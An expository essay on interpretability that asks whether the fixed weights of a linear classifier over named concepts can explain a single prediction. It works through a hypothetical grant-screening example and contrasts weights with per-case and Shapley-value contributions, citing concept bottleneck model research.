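# Whether global concept weights can explain individual predictions of linear classifiers

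## What does a linear classifier over concepts compute?

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an input, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products and picks a class according to the total. Logistic regression, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine all have this form and differ mainly in how training sets the weights. The numbers can be any measurements, such as word counts or a borrower's income. In a linear classifier over concepts, each number represents how strongly a concept is present. In this field, a concept is a property with an ordinary name that is used as an input to a classifier, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray, "red head" in a photograph of a bird or "detailed budget" in a grant proposal.

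Since every weight has a readable name, developers often present the list of weights as an explanation of the model. A large positive weight on "red head" for some species of woodpecker, for example, means that a red head counts towards that species in every photograph. It is much less clear what someone can learn from the list about a single decision, such as the rejection of her own application, or whether a large weight gives her any reason to change something.

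### The score and the threshold

Write $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the concept scores of one input, that is, the numbers a model assigns to it for how strongly each of $n$ concepts is present. Write $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, which textbooks call the bias or intercept. The classifier computes

$$s = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n + b$$

and $s$ is the score. Training sets the weights and the constant once, from examples whose correct class people have already marked. After that only the concept scores differ from one input to the next.

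With two classes, the classifier answers yes if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0, and no otherwise. Shifting the threshold and the score's constant by the same amount leaves every decision unchanged, so a threshold of 1 with a constant of −2 is equivalent to a threshold of 0 with a constant of −3.

Many applications need a probability as well as a decision. Logistic regression, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, gets one by passing the score through the sigmoid function,

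$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. Running the function backwards gives $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, and this is why the score also goes by the name of logit. The word "linear" applies to the score only. An extra 0.1 of a concept with weight 3 always adds 0.3 to the score, whatever the other concept scores are. The effect on the probability depends on where the score already stood: one extra point takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the score was 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if it was 3.

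Jurafsky and Martin classify film reviews as positive or negative using six features, including the number of positive words (weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (weight −5.0). With the other four features and the constant included, a short review with three positive words and two negative ones has a score of 0.833 and a probability of 0.70 of being positive. They conclude from the two weights that negative words are "about twice as important as positive words". Such comparisons, which people also make between concepts, need care even for word counts because a weight depends on the units of its feature. Counting positive words in pairs, for example, would double their weight to 5.0 without changing any decision. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.

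With more than two classes, every class $k$ has its own weights and its own constant, and so its own score $s_k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1,

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and the class with the highest score wins. (With exactly two classes this gives the same answer as the sigmoid of the difference $s_1 - s_2$.) A concept now has one weight per class. In a three-way version of the film review task, Jurafsky and Martin give the presence of an exclamation mark a weight of 3.5 for the positive class, 3.1 for the negative class and −5.3 for the neutral class. Seen alone, the 3.5 looks like strong evidence for a positive review. Against a negative review, though, the exclamation mark is worth only the difference, 0.4. One could add 10 to all three weights without changing a single probability, since the addition multiplies every term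 of the softmax by the same factor. So in a many-class model the size of one weight means little until one sets it beside the weights of the same concept for the other classes.

### Where the concept scores come from

The formula takes concept scores as input, so another model must first compute them from the raw input, such as a photograph or a proposal. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave systems with these two stages their now standard name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first model $g$ turns the raw input $x$ into predicted concept scores, and a second model $f$ predicts the class from those scores, so the whole system is $f(g(x))$. The concept scores are called a "bottleneck" because the input can affect the decision only through them.

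"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes one such model that grades knee osteoarthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space, and another that distinguishes 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Only the bird model ends in a linear classifier, with 22,400 concept weights; in the x-ray model $f$ is a small neural network. Restricting the models to concepts had little effect on accuracy. The best version of the bird model misidentified the species in 19.9 per cent of images, against 17.5 per cent for a comparable network trained without concepts, and on the x-rays the best concept versions did slightly better than the ordinary network.

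Koh and colleagues used concept labels that came from people. Radiologists had assessed the x-rays, and the bird dataset included annotated attributes. Such labels are expensive, and later work has looked for substitutes. One is a concept direction, or concept activation vector, described in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023). A researcher feeds a trained network some images that contain a concept, such as stripes, and some that do not, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the direction for "stripes", and how far a new image's activations extend along it can serve as the concept score. A less laborious method uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. The concept score is then the similarity between the image's vector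 and the vector of the concept's name. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses such similarities to train a bottleneck without human concept labels.

A more recent approach starts from what an existing network has already learned. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a list of numbers that are mostly zero, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for each pattern after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that do not. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in about a thousand images and train new concept scores on those marks. This produced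 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Concept scores from any of these approaches can also carry information about the class that their names don't describe, a problem called leakage.

The routes also differ in what a given score means. Some models use concept scores between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent. De Santis and colleagues standardise their scores before the final classifier, so 0 means an average amount of the concept and a negative score means less than average. The formula is the same, but a reader who does not know the scale can easily misread the sum.

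### Two rejected proposals

For example, a hypothetical research funder screens grant proposals with a linear classifier over four concepts, each scored from 0 to 1: a named partner, a detailed budget, a prior award to the applicant, and vague aims. The constant is −2.0, and the funder accepts a proposal if its total score is at least 0.

| Concept | Weight | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Average over all proposals |
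|---|---|---|---|---|
| named partner | +3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| detailed budget | +2.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| prior award | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| vague aims | −2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | **−0.9** | **−0.4** | **0.25** |

For Applicant 1 the sum is

$$3.0(0.9) + 2.0(0.2) + 1.5(0) - 2.5(0.8) - 2.0 = 2.7 + 0.4 + 0 - 2.0 - 2.0 = -0.9$$

and for Applicant 2 it is

$$3.0(0.1) + 2.0(0.9) + 1.5(0) - 2.5(0.2) - 2.0 = 0.3 + 1.8 + 0 - 0.5 - 2.0 = -0.4$$

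The funder rejects both proposals. If the classifier is a logistic regression, their scores correspond to acceptance probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.40. A proposal with average concept scores would score 0.25 and pass. Because the formula is linear, 0.25 is also the average score of all the proposals, but this doesn't determine what share of them pass.

The two proposals have little in common except that neither applicant has a prior award. Applicant 1 has a partner, a thin budget and very unclear aims. Applicant 2 has a careful budget, fairly clear aims and almost no partner involvement. The classifier rejected both proposals using the same four weights and the same constant.

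### Explaining the model and explaining a decision

Suppose the funder sends each applicant the list of weights. Both receive the same list, since the weights do not depend on the proposal. This is usually called a global explanation because it describes how the model behaves over all inputs. A local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one input. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) similarly defines global interpretability as being able to follow "the whole logic of a model", as one can with a small decision tree, and local interpretability as understanding the reasons for one specific decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its example of a local question, and adds that answers to such questions do not lead to an understanding of the whole system.

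Builders of concept models often present global explanations and explanations of single predictions side by side. De Santis and colleagues draw a diagram of the weights for two ImageNet classes, "Modem" and "Radio". The classes share concepts related to ports and antennas, and differ mainly in indicator lights for the modem and control knobs for the radio. This diagram is global, so it applies to every photograph of either object. For a single image, they draw a different chart, which shows the weights multiplied by that image's concept scores.

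To explain a single prediction of the funder's classifier, a person needs the proposal's concept scores as well as the global weights, so that she can redo the sum. With the weights alone, she cannot even tell whether the funder accepted the proposal. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) comes close to treating local explanations as unnecessary when it claims that anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. For this classifier, the claim is true only of someone who also has the concept scores.

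*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines "local" more technically. It defines a global explanation as a simple model that closely approximates the original over the whole region where people mean to use it, and a local explanation as one that does so within some distance $r$ of a particular input. If the concept scores are the input and the funder's score is what we approximate, the four weights and the constant reproduce the score exactly near Applicant 1, so by this definition they are a perfect local explanation of her result. They are also a perfect local explanation of Applicant 2's result and of every acceptance the funder ever made. The definition makes sense for a complicated model, which may behave very differently near one input than it does elsewhere. But a linear score behaves the same way everywhere, so a good approximation near one applicant's scores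 doesn't show what set her proposal apart, which is what she wants to know.

She wants to know why the funder rejected this proposal and what she could do about it. The first question is about a sum that the classifier has already computed, while the second is about changes she can make outside the classifier, which have yet to affect the sum. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to call for a list of concepts in order of importance.

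Koh and colleagues are careful about this difference. A doctor using a concept bottleneck model can overwrite a concept score and see whether the predicted grade changes, but this edits a number in the model without changing the patient. They imagine a model that predicts arthritis partly from swelling, because the two often occur together. Swelling may be a reasonable basis for the prediction, and correcting a wrong swelling score may well improve it. But directly inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not affect whether the patient had arthritis.

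## What do fixed weights leave out of a particular case?

Training fixed the funder's weights before anyone applied, so a list of those weights gives every applicant the same explanation, whether the funder accepted or rejected her.

Suppose a third applicant has the same concept scores as Applicant 2, except that she has won an award before and so scores 1 for "prior award". Her total is −0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1, and the funder accepts. She and Applicant 2 receive the same list but opposite decisions. The difference in decisions is due entirely to "prior award", which has the smallest weight of the four. Someone who had only the list would more likely have attributed it to the named partner.

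A defender of the weights could point out that explanations are often general. The same law of gravity helps explain every fall, but it explains a particular fall only together with facts about that fall, such as the height. In the funder's sum, the weights correspond to the law and the concept scores to the height.

### Large weights with small effects

Without the concept scores, a large weight is a poor guide to what affected a particular prediction. One reason is that the concept may be missing from the case. "Named partner" has the largest weight, 3.0, but it adds only 0.3 to Applicant 2's score because her proposal has almost no partner involvement. Her budget has a smaller weight but adds 1.8.

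The concept may also be close to its maximum already. Applicant 1 has a partner score of 0.9, and raising it to 1.0 would add 0.3 and leave her at −0.6, still rejected. If she takes the list as advice, she'll look for a better partner, even though her proposal needs other improvements more.

Many small weights can outweigh a large one. Suppose the funder adds thirty minor concepts to the classifier, such as missing page numbers or undefined abbreviations, each with a weight of −0.15. A proposal that has all thirty loses 4.5 points, more than a perfect partner score can make up. "Named partner" would still be first on the list, and the thirty concepts that caused the proposal to fail would all be at the bottom.

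### Units

A weight depends on the units of its concept score, so the order of the list does too. If the funder marks budgets from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the weight of "detailed budget" must fall from 2.0 to 0.2 to keep the sums the same. Applicant 2's budget still adds 1.8, since 0.2 × 9 = 2.0 × 0.9. No decision changes, but the concept drops from third place to last.

Standardising repairs this. Let $m_i$ be the mean of concept $i$ over all proposals and $d_i$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean. Each term of the sum can then take the form

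$$w_ic_i = (w_id_i)\,\frac{c_i-m_i}{d_i} + w_im_i$$

The fraction is the standardised concept score, $w_id_i$ is its weight, and $w_im_i$ is added to the constant. Multiplying a concept score by ten multiplies $d_i$ by ten and divides $w_i$ by ten, so the standardised weight stays the same. For the funder, the new constant is 0.25, the score of the average proposal.

If the standard deviations are 0.2 for the partner, 0.4 for the budget, 0.4 for the prior award and 0.2 for vague aims, the standardised weights are 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5. The budget now has the largest weight, and the partner and the prior award are tied. This comparison is fairer because standardised weights measure the effect of a typical difference between proposals, and a full point of partner score is larger than that.

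The standardised list is still the same for every applicant, and it now depends on who else applied. If next year's proposals vary less in their budgets, "detailed budget" will get a smaller standardised weight even if the classifier doesn't change. Standardising especially understates rare concepts. If only one applicant in a hundred had a prior award, its standard deviation would be about 0.1 and its standardised weight about 0.15, by far the smallest of the four. An applicant with the award would still gain 1.5 points from it.

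Rescaling a concept after training, as in the budget example, is harmless, but rescaling it before training can change the classifier itself. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and a concept measured in units that give smaller numbers needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

### Sensitivity and effect

A weight gives the rate at which the score changes with the concept, which is the same for every applicant. It is the derivative of the score with respect to the concept score, or one component of the gradient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this gradient to define saliency, a common method for measuring how sensitive a model's output is to each input.

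How sensitive the score is to a concept and how much the concept did to the score are different quantities. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of a person's capital in ten years,

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts she puts into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra euro does far more good in the second. But if she has put 10,000 euros into the first and 100 into the second, the first accounts for 10,500 euros of her capital and the second for 1,000. Asked where her next euro should go, one would point to the second investment, and asked where her money came from, to the first.

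Ancona and colleagues measure the effect of an input by replacing it with a baseline value, often zero, and seeing how far the output moves. For a linear score this gives

$$s(c) - s(c \text{ with } c_i = 0) = w_ic_i$$

which is the weight multiplied by the concept score, a quantity known as the concept's contribution. (They call the gradient "local" and the effect "global", because the gradient concerns tiny changes around the input. For a linear classifier this is the reverse of the usage here, in which the weights are the global explanation.)

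Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) applied plain gradients to a regression problem in which three of the variables had linear effects. All three received a relevance of about 1 throughout, and the paper judges such methods unsuitable for explaining effects on individual predictions. *BALANCE* (2023), which uses a linear model to trace faults to their root causes, computes attribution scores by multiplying the gradient by the input. It calls the regression coefficient a "tempting choice" of score but doesn't use it on its own because it describes only sensitivity.

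Two things about the weights do carry over to each individual case. The first is the sign: a concept with a positive weight never lowers anyone's score by increasing. The other concerns weights of exactly zero. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, note that for a linear model over concepts,

$$w_i = 0 \iff \text{the prediction is independent of concept } i \text{ given all the other concepts}$$

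Once the other concept scores are fixed, the only part of the sum that can still vary is $w_ic_i$, and with a weight of zero this doesn't vary either. (The converse needs the concept to have some freedom left. If "budget present" and "budget missing" always add up to 1, fixing one fixes the other, and the prediction is trivially independent of each given the other, whatever the weights are.)

A zero weight is informative about a single decision. If a classifier gave zero weight to the applicant's age, every rejected applicant would know that her age score added nothing to the sum, though age could still be linked to something else in the sum. Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a classifier whose predictions of "dog" do not depend on "stick" once "tail" and "paws" are known, although sticks and dogs often appear together in the photographs. A nonzero weight is much less informative about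 an individual, since it shows that the concept can affect the score but not whether it did. Teneggi and Sulam therefore treat linear weights as evidence about global structure only, and they develop separate tests for single inputs.

### Fifty thousand words

Word-based document classifiers have the same form as the funder's, with words in place of concepts, but far more weights. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Such applications have vocabularies of tens of thousands to millions of words, which Martens and Provost argue makes it very difficult to understand how even a linear model classifies documents. Regardless of the model's size, someone who asks why it blocked her page needs to know how it works on that page, not how it works in general, a distinction they also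 draw.

Keeping only the words with the largest weights makes the list readable. These words would affect the classifier's output most if they appeared, but the page in question may not contain any of them. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and the page uses 300, the other 49,700 weights are multiplied by zero, so even a complete and correct list of the top fifty words may include none that contributed to the prediction.

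Martens and Provost start their own explanations from the document. For one page that the classifier had labelled as adult content, their explanation was that removing six words, including "erotic", "enter" and "welcome", would change the label. "Welcome" is relevant because adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age, but an analyst reading down a list of weights would have had little reason to notice it.

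Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, apply the argument to decision systems in general. They grant that a global explanation can be regarded as explaining every decision the model might make, but its purpose is to describe the model as a whole. Being able to explain a model doesn't mean being able to explain each of its decisions.

### Weights as explanations in 2026

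Researchers still use weights to measure importance. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers whose last layer before the linear classifier outputs only zeros and ones. A language model names a concept for each output by comparing the classes that activate it with those that don't. Park and colleagues define a concept's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight, and list the five most important concepts for Bewick's wren. They then use these five concepts to explain why the image classifier got one photograph of the species wrong.

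| Meaning of a 1 | Absolute weight | Correctly classified wrens | Misclassified wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives on land | 0.107 | 1 | 1 |
| hooked or spear-like bill | 0.094 | 1 | 0 |
| open grassland | 0.092 | 0 | 1 |
| snatches its food | 0.088 | 0 | 1 |
| no yellow plumage | 0.084 | 1 | 0 |

The concept with the largest weight has the same value in both columns, so it can't explain the mistake. The columns of zeros and ones provide the whole explanation, because the values of the other four concepts have all flipped. A concept can also rank high on the list and add nothing to the score. In a correctly classified wren, "open grassland" and "snatches its food" are both 0, so weight times value is 0 for each.

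Taking the absolute value hides whether a concept raises or lowers the wren score. If the weights are positive for the concepts a typical wren has and negative for the two it lacks, the four flips lower the photograph's wren score by 0.36 points, more than three times the largest weight. The five weights are also nearly equal, and the layer has hundreds of outputs, so the sixth concept and those after it may well matter almost as much.

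Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) distinguish more carefully between global and individual explanations in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*. Their model grades pain in sheep from eight concepts on a clinical scale, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye. They call its table of weights "a global explanation", and for single animals they report each weight multiplied by the animal's score for that concept. In one sheep in moderate pain, a rotated ear added 0.473 to the score for that grade and a partly closed eye added 0.098.

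They also warn that the raw signs of their weights mean nothing. The concept scores for each part of the face add up to 1, so one could raise all the weights for the ears by the same amount and lower the constant to match, and every prediction would stay the same. They therefore centre the weights within each part of the face before reading them. Even after centring, the largest weight towards "no pain", +0.619, belongs to a nose drawn into an extended V. This is the most severe nose state on the clinical scale, and annotators had recorded it in one of 1,941 facial regions. As a guide to what experts would see in an ordinary sheep, the top of that column is useless. (The model itself often detects the extended V where the annotators did not, which is a problem with the concept scores.)

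### Are the important concepts in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured the mismatch between concept weights and individual images. They define a concept's global importance for a class as its weight, and its local importance for an image as the weight multiplied by the image's concept score. They tested both on the 200 bird species and 112 concepts used in Koh and colleagues' bird model. Their model was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which computes concept scores from concept directions in an already trained network's activations and trains a linear classifier on those scores.

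For each test image, Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts separately by weight, by concept score and by the product of the two. The percentages below show what share of the top concepts in each ranking annotators had marked as present.

| Ranking by | Top concept, all images | Top five, all images | Top concept, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 39.2 | 37.1 | 48.5 |
| weight × concept score | 49.3 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
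| concept score | 84.3 | 77.2 | 85.4 |

In about six out of ten images, the concept with the largest weight did not appear in the image. Even when the model identified the bird correctly, this happened about half the time. Multiplying the weight by the concept score improved this by only ten percentage points over all images. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the model's five most important concepts included "black throat", but "white throat" ranked first.

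The test measures whether a concept is present, not how much it influences the prediction. Ranking concepts by score does best, but it ignores the classifier. Aysel and colleagues call this ranking misleading as a measure of importance and describe their measures as sanity checks. An absent concept can also legitimately affect a prediction. Concept scores in this model can be negative, and a negative weight multiplied by a negative score is a positive term, so the lack of a white throat may be good evidence for a black-throated bird. Some of the low figures may therefore arise because the classifier uses absence as evidence, and others because the concept scores don't match their names. Either way, the explanation fails for someone who reads "white throat" as a description of the bird in front of her.

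They also compared each concept's weights across the 200 species with how often annotators had marked the concept in each species. Weights can be any number while the annotations run from 0 to 1, so they used cosine similarity, which ignores scale and runs from −1 to 1. Many concepts scored low, and "black eye colour" scored −0.63. These scores are weaker evidence against the weights than they look, because a classifier is trained to tell species apart, which doesn't require weighting a concept that many birds share in proportion to how common it is.

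### When is a short list enough?

The best defence of the weights is that an explanation may need little else. With four concepts, an applicant who also has her concept scores can redo the sum in a minute and see how far the total fell below the threshold, and few explanations of a complicated model are nearly as easy to check.

The case for explaining predictions with fixed weights is strongest where people can supply the concept scores themselves. Martens and Provost report that in credit scoring, the only models that win acceptance are linear ones with a few well-understood variables, even where nonlinear models predict better. Regulators there want every possible decision to be justifiable, often before the system goes into use. They are asking about the model, so the weights answer their question. If the variables are ones such as income and years in a job, a rejected borrower also knows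 her own values and can use the weights to work out how each one affected her score.

Applicant 1 knows that she has never won an award, but she doesn't know how vague the model judged her aims to be. If she guesses 0.4 where the model computed 0.8, her sum comes to 0.1 instead of −0.9, and she wrongly concludes that the funder accepted her. Even a complete list of weights can therefore be misleading if the funder withholds the concept scores.

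A shortened list can leave the decision open even when the concept scores are available. Let $s_{\text{shown}}$ be the constant plus the terms for the concepts on the list. If concept scores run from 0 to 1, the full score must satisfy

$$s_{\text{shown}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{omitted}\\ w_i<0}} w_i \;\le\; s \;\le\; s_{\text{shown}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{omitted}\\ w_i>0}} w_i$$

and the list settles the decision only if both ends of this range are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the funder shows only its two largest weights, for the partner and for vague aims. The omitted concepts can add anything from 0 to 3.5 points. Applicant 1's score could then be anywhere from −1.3 to 2.2, and Applicant 2's anywhere from −2.2 to 1.3, so neither can tell from the list why she failed. For a proposal with a perfect partner score and no vagueness at all, the lowest possible score is 1.0,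 and the two weights are enough to explain why it passed. With no partner and entirely vague aims, the highest possible score is −1.0, and they are enough to explain the rejection. Short lists work for clear-cut cases like these and fail for people near the threshold.

The number of concepts matters too. To check why a classifier with 112 concepts chose one bird species over another, a person needs 112 concept scores and 112 weights for each of the two species. De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts. Teneggi and Sulam use around twenty, and cite earlier research showing that people learn from such explanations only when they are succinct. With more concepts than that, someone has to decide which terms of the sum to omit, and choosing by the weights alone would omit the same terms for every bird of a species.

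## How are weights and concept values combined to explain one prediction?

The simplest explanation of one prediction lists the raw contribution of every concept, that is, its weight times its concept score, $w_ic_i$. Applicant 1 may find her list odd. Her budget scores only 0.2, against an average of 0.6, and yet it counts in her favour, with +0.4. This happens because a raw contribution compares her with a proposal that has no budget detail at all, and even a thin budget beats that. The centred contribution compares her with the average over all proposals, $m_i$, instead:

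$$w_i(c_i-m_i)$$

For her budget this gives 2.0 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.8.

| Applicant 1 | Raw contribution | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|
| named partner | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| detailed budget | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| prior award | 0 | −0.3 |
| vague aims | −2.0 | −1.25 |
| starting value | −2.0 | +0.25 |
| **Score** | **−0.9** | **−0.9** |

The raw column starts from the constant, which is the score of a proposal with none of the four concepts. The centred column starts from the score of the average proposal, which would have passed. The four centred contributions add up to −1.15, which is Applicant 1's score minus the average proposal's score.

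Any other set of concept scores $r$ can serve as the reference point in the same way, because

$$s(c) = s(r) + \sum_i w_i(c_i-r_i)$$

The constant is part of both $s(c)$ and $s(r)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. Setting every $r_i$ to 0 gives the raw contributions, and setting every $r_i$ to $m_i$ gives the centred ones. The equation holds for every reference point, so an explanation adding up to the right score is no evidence that its reference point is sensible.

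### The Shapley value of a linear score

The centred form has a justification from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a group's gains among its members. Each member's share is the change in the total when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied this to single predictions. The members are the feature values of one input, and the gain is the difference between the prediction for that input and the expected prediction when none of its features are known.

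For the funder, a concept joins when someone learns its score. Let $S$ be the set of concepts whose scores she already knows, and suppose that the others vary over the population independently of these. Her best guess for each unknown concept is then its average, and the score she expects is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i\in S} w_ic_i + \sum_{i\notin S} w_im_i$$

When she learns one more concept $j$, its term changes from $w_jm_j$ to $w_jc_j$ and the rest of the sum stays as it was:

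$$v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S) = w_j(c_j-m_j)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $S$, so the change is the same whatever she knew before. The Shapley value, which averages this change over all orders, is therefore the centred contribution.

Applicant 1's score illustrates this. If one learns about her partner first, then her budget, her lack of an award and her vague aims, the expected score goes from 0.25 to 1.45, 0.65, 0.35 and −0.9. In the reverse order it goes from 0.25 to −1.0, −1.3, −2.1 and −0.9. The partner adds 1.2 both times, as it would in any of the 24 possible orders. (If the concepts are correlated and one uses the known scores to guess the unknown ones, the order does matter and the Shapley values can differ.)

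Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed the averaging because most classifiers are not linear. Their example classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two yes/no inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either of them changes nothing, so a method that hides one input at a time assigns both a contribution of zero. With both hidden, the expected output is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 1/8. A linear score has no such interactions, so one subtraction and one multiplication are enough to calculate each concept's contribution.

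The Shapley value is also the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove a similar uniqueness result and use it to recommend their method, SHAP, to everyone who explains predictions by adding up effects.

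These conditions determine how to divide the gain but not where to start measuring it. If "unknown" means a concept score of zero instead of an average one, the derivation above works with 0 in place of $m_i$ and yields the raw contributions, which also meet all four conditions. *The Explanation Game* makes the same criticism of this literature in general, which had concentrated on the axioms and offered little justification for the games to which it applied them.

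Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with how people divide credit, in two tasks with 30 and 52 participants. In one, a sickness score depended on fever and cough. In the other, three men won money based on the best quiz score among them. Participants' answers agreed more with SHAP than with the competing methods. But both tasks have an obvious zero (no symptoms, no correct answers), so they do not test whether people would choose the average as a reference point.

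### How the idea developed

Contributions were used to explain predictions before they were linked to Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mention ExplainD, a 2006 framework that uses contributions to explain additive classifiers, which include linear ones. A year before SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj's method and contrasted it with using a linear model's single vector of coefficients to describe all samples at once.

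Lundberg and Lee give the centred formula for linear models and credit it to a 2014 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their version seems to start from the wrong value, the constant $b$. For Applicant 1, this would make the total −2.0 − 1.15 = −3.15 instead of −0.9. The starting value has to be the average score, as it is in a diagram elsewhere in their paper.

Researchers began building image classifiers whose final layer takes concepts as inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues describe Interpretable Basis Decomposition (Zhou and colleagues, 2018) as an early example, although it relied on labelled concept data and kept an uninterpretable component. In their own label-free concept bottleneck model, every input to the final classifier is a named concept.

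### The charts of a label-free model

Oikarinen and colleagues turn an existing image network into a concept bottleneck model in four steps.

1. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the features, typical surroundings and broader categories of each class. From its answers they delete long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that hardly occur in the training images, and phrases too close to a class name, since "a cat" would not explain why an image shows a cat. In one run on a dataset with ten classes, this and a later check reduced 177 phrases to 142.
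2. They run the network and CLIP over the training images, and store the network's activations and CLIP's similarity between each image and each phrase.
3. They train a new layer that computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the activations. Training makes the score high for the images that CLIP rates as most similar to the phrase. They then drop concepts that the layer does not reproduce well on images held back from training.
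4. They fit a linear classifier to the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and leaves between 25 and 35 per class.

For ImageNet this produced 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of 72.0 per cent, against 76.1 per cent for the original network.

To explain a single image, they multiply each standardised concept score by its weight. Standardising has already subtracted each concept's mean $m_j$, so in the original units the product is $w_{kj}(c_j-m_j)$, the centred contribution of concept $j$ to class $k$ rather than its raw contribution. The bars in their charts therefore compare each image with the average training image.

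In the chart for a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most. The lack of "a rosy breast" also raises the score. The charts mark such concepts with "NOT", which means that the concept score is below average. In their diagrams of the weights, however, Oikarinen and colleagues use "NOT" for a negative weight.

| Concept score | Weight | Contribution | Label in weight diagram | Label in contribution chart |
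|---|---|---|---|---|
| above average | positive | positive | concept | concept |
| above average | negative | negative | NOT concept | concept |
| below average | positive | negative | concept | NOT concept |
| below average | negative | positive | NOT concept | NOT concept |

Someone who has learned to read one kind of picture will misread the two middle rows in the other.

"NOT" means that a concept scored below its average, so the concept may still be present. Applicant 2 scores 0.2 for vague aims and the average is 0.3, so a chart in this style would give her a bar of +0.25 for "NOT vague aims", even though the model detected some vagueness. Similarly, editing a standardised score to 0 sets the concept to its average rather than removing it. In one of Oikarinen and colleagues' examples, the model misclassifies a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, with a standardised score of 2.70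 for "a hat". Setting this score to 0 corrects the prediction, but the edited input still has an average score for "a hat".

Oikarinen and colleagues asked online workers to compare explanations of 350 images. About 65 per cent of the ratings favoured the label-free model over an ordinary network whose neurons were named afterwards. The workers saw only the names of the top five concepts, without the sizes of their contributions or any "NOT" concepts. The result suggests that the named concepts look relevant to people, but it cannot show whether people understand the contribution bars.

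### When absence counts as a reason

If a concept is missing from an image and its score is exactly 0, it contributes nothing to a raw explanation but contributes $-w_im_i$ to a centred one. The centred contribution depends on how common the concept is, so its absence can matter a lot if nearly every image has it but makes almost no difference if nearly every image lacks it. People treat absence in a fairly similar way, since they would mention that a dog has three legs but not that it has no wings.

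Absent concepts can also make raw contributions if concept scores can be negative, as they can in Aysel and colleagues' bird model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four models on the same 200 bird species and 112 concepts. They measured each concept's share of a prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through a network. Lundberg and Lee note that this method uses zero as its reference point. For a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, two of the models assigned positive relevance only to concepts they had predicted as present. The other two assigned positive relevance to absent concepts and negative relevance to present ones, a pattern that recurred often, though not for every image.

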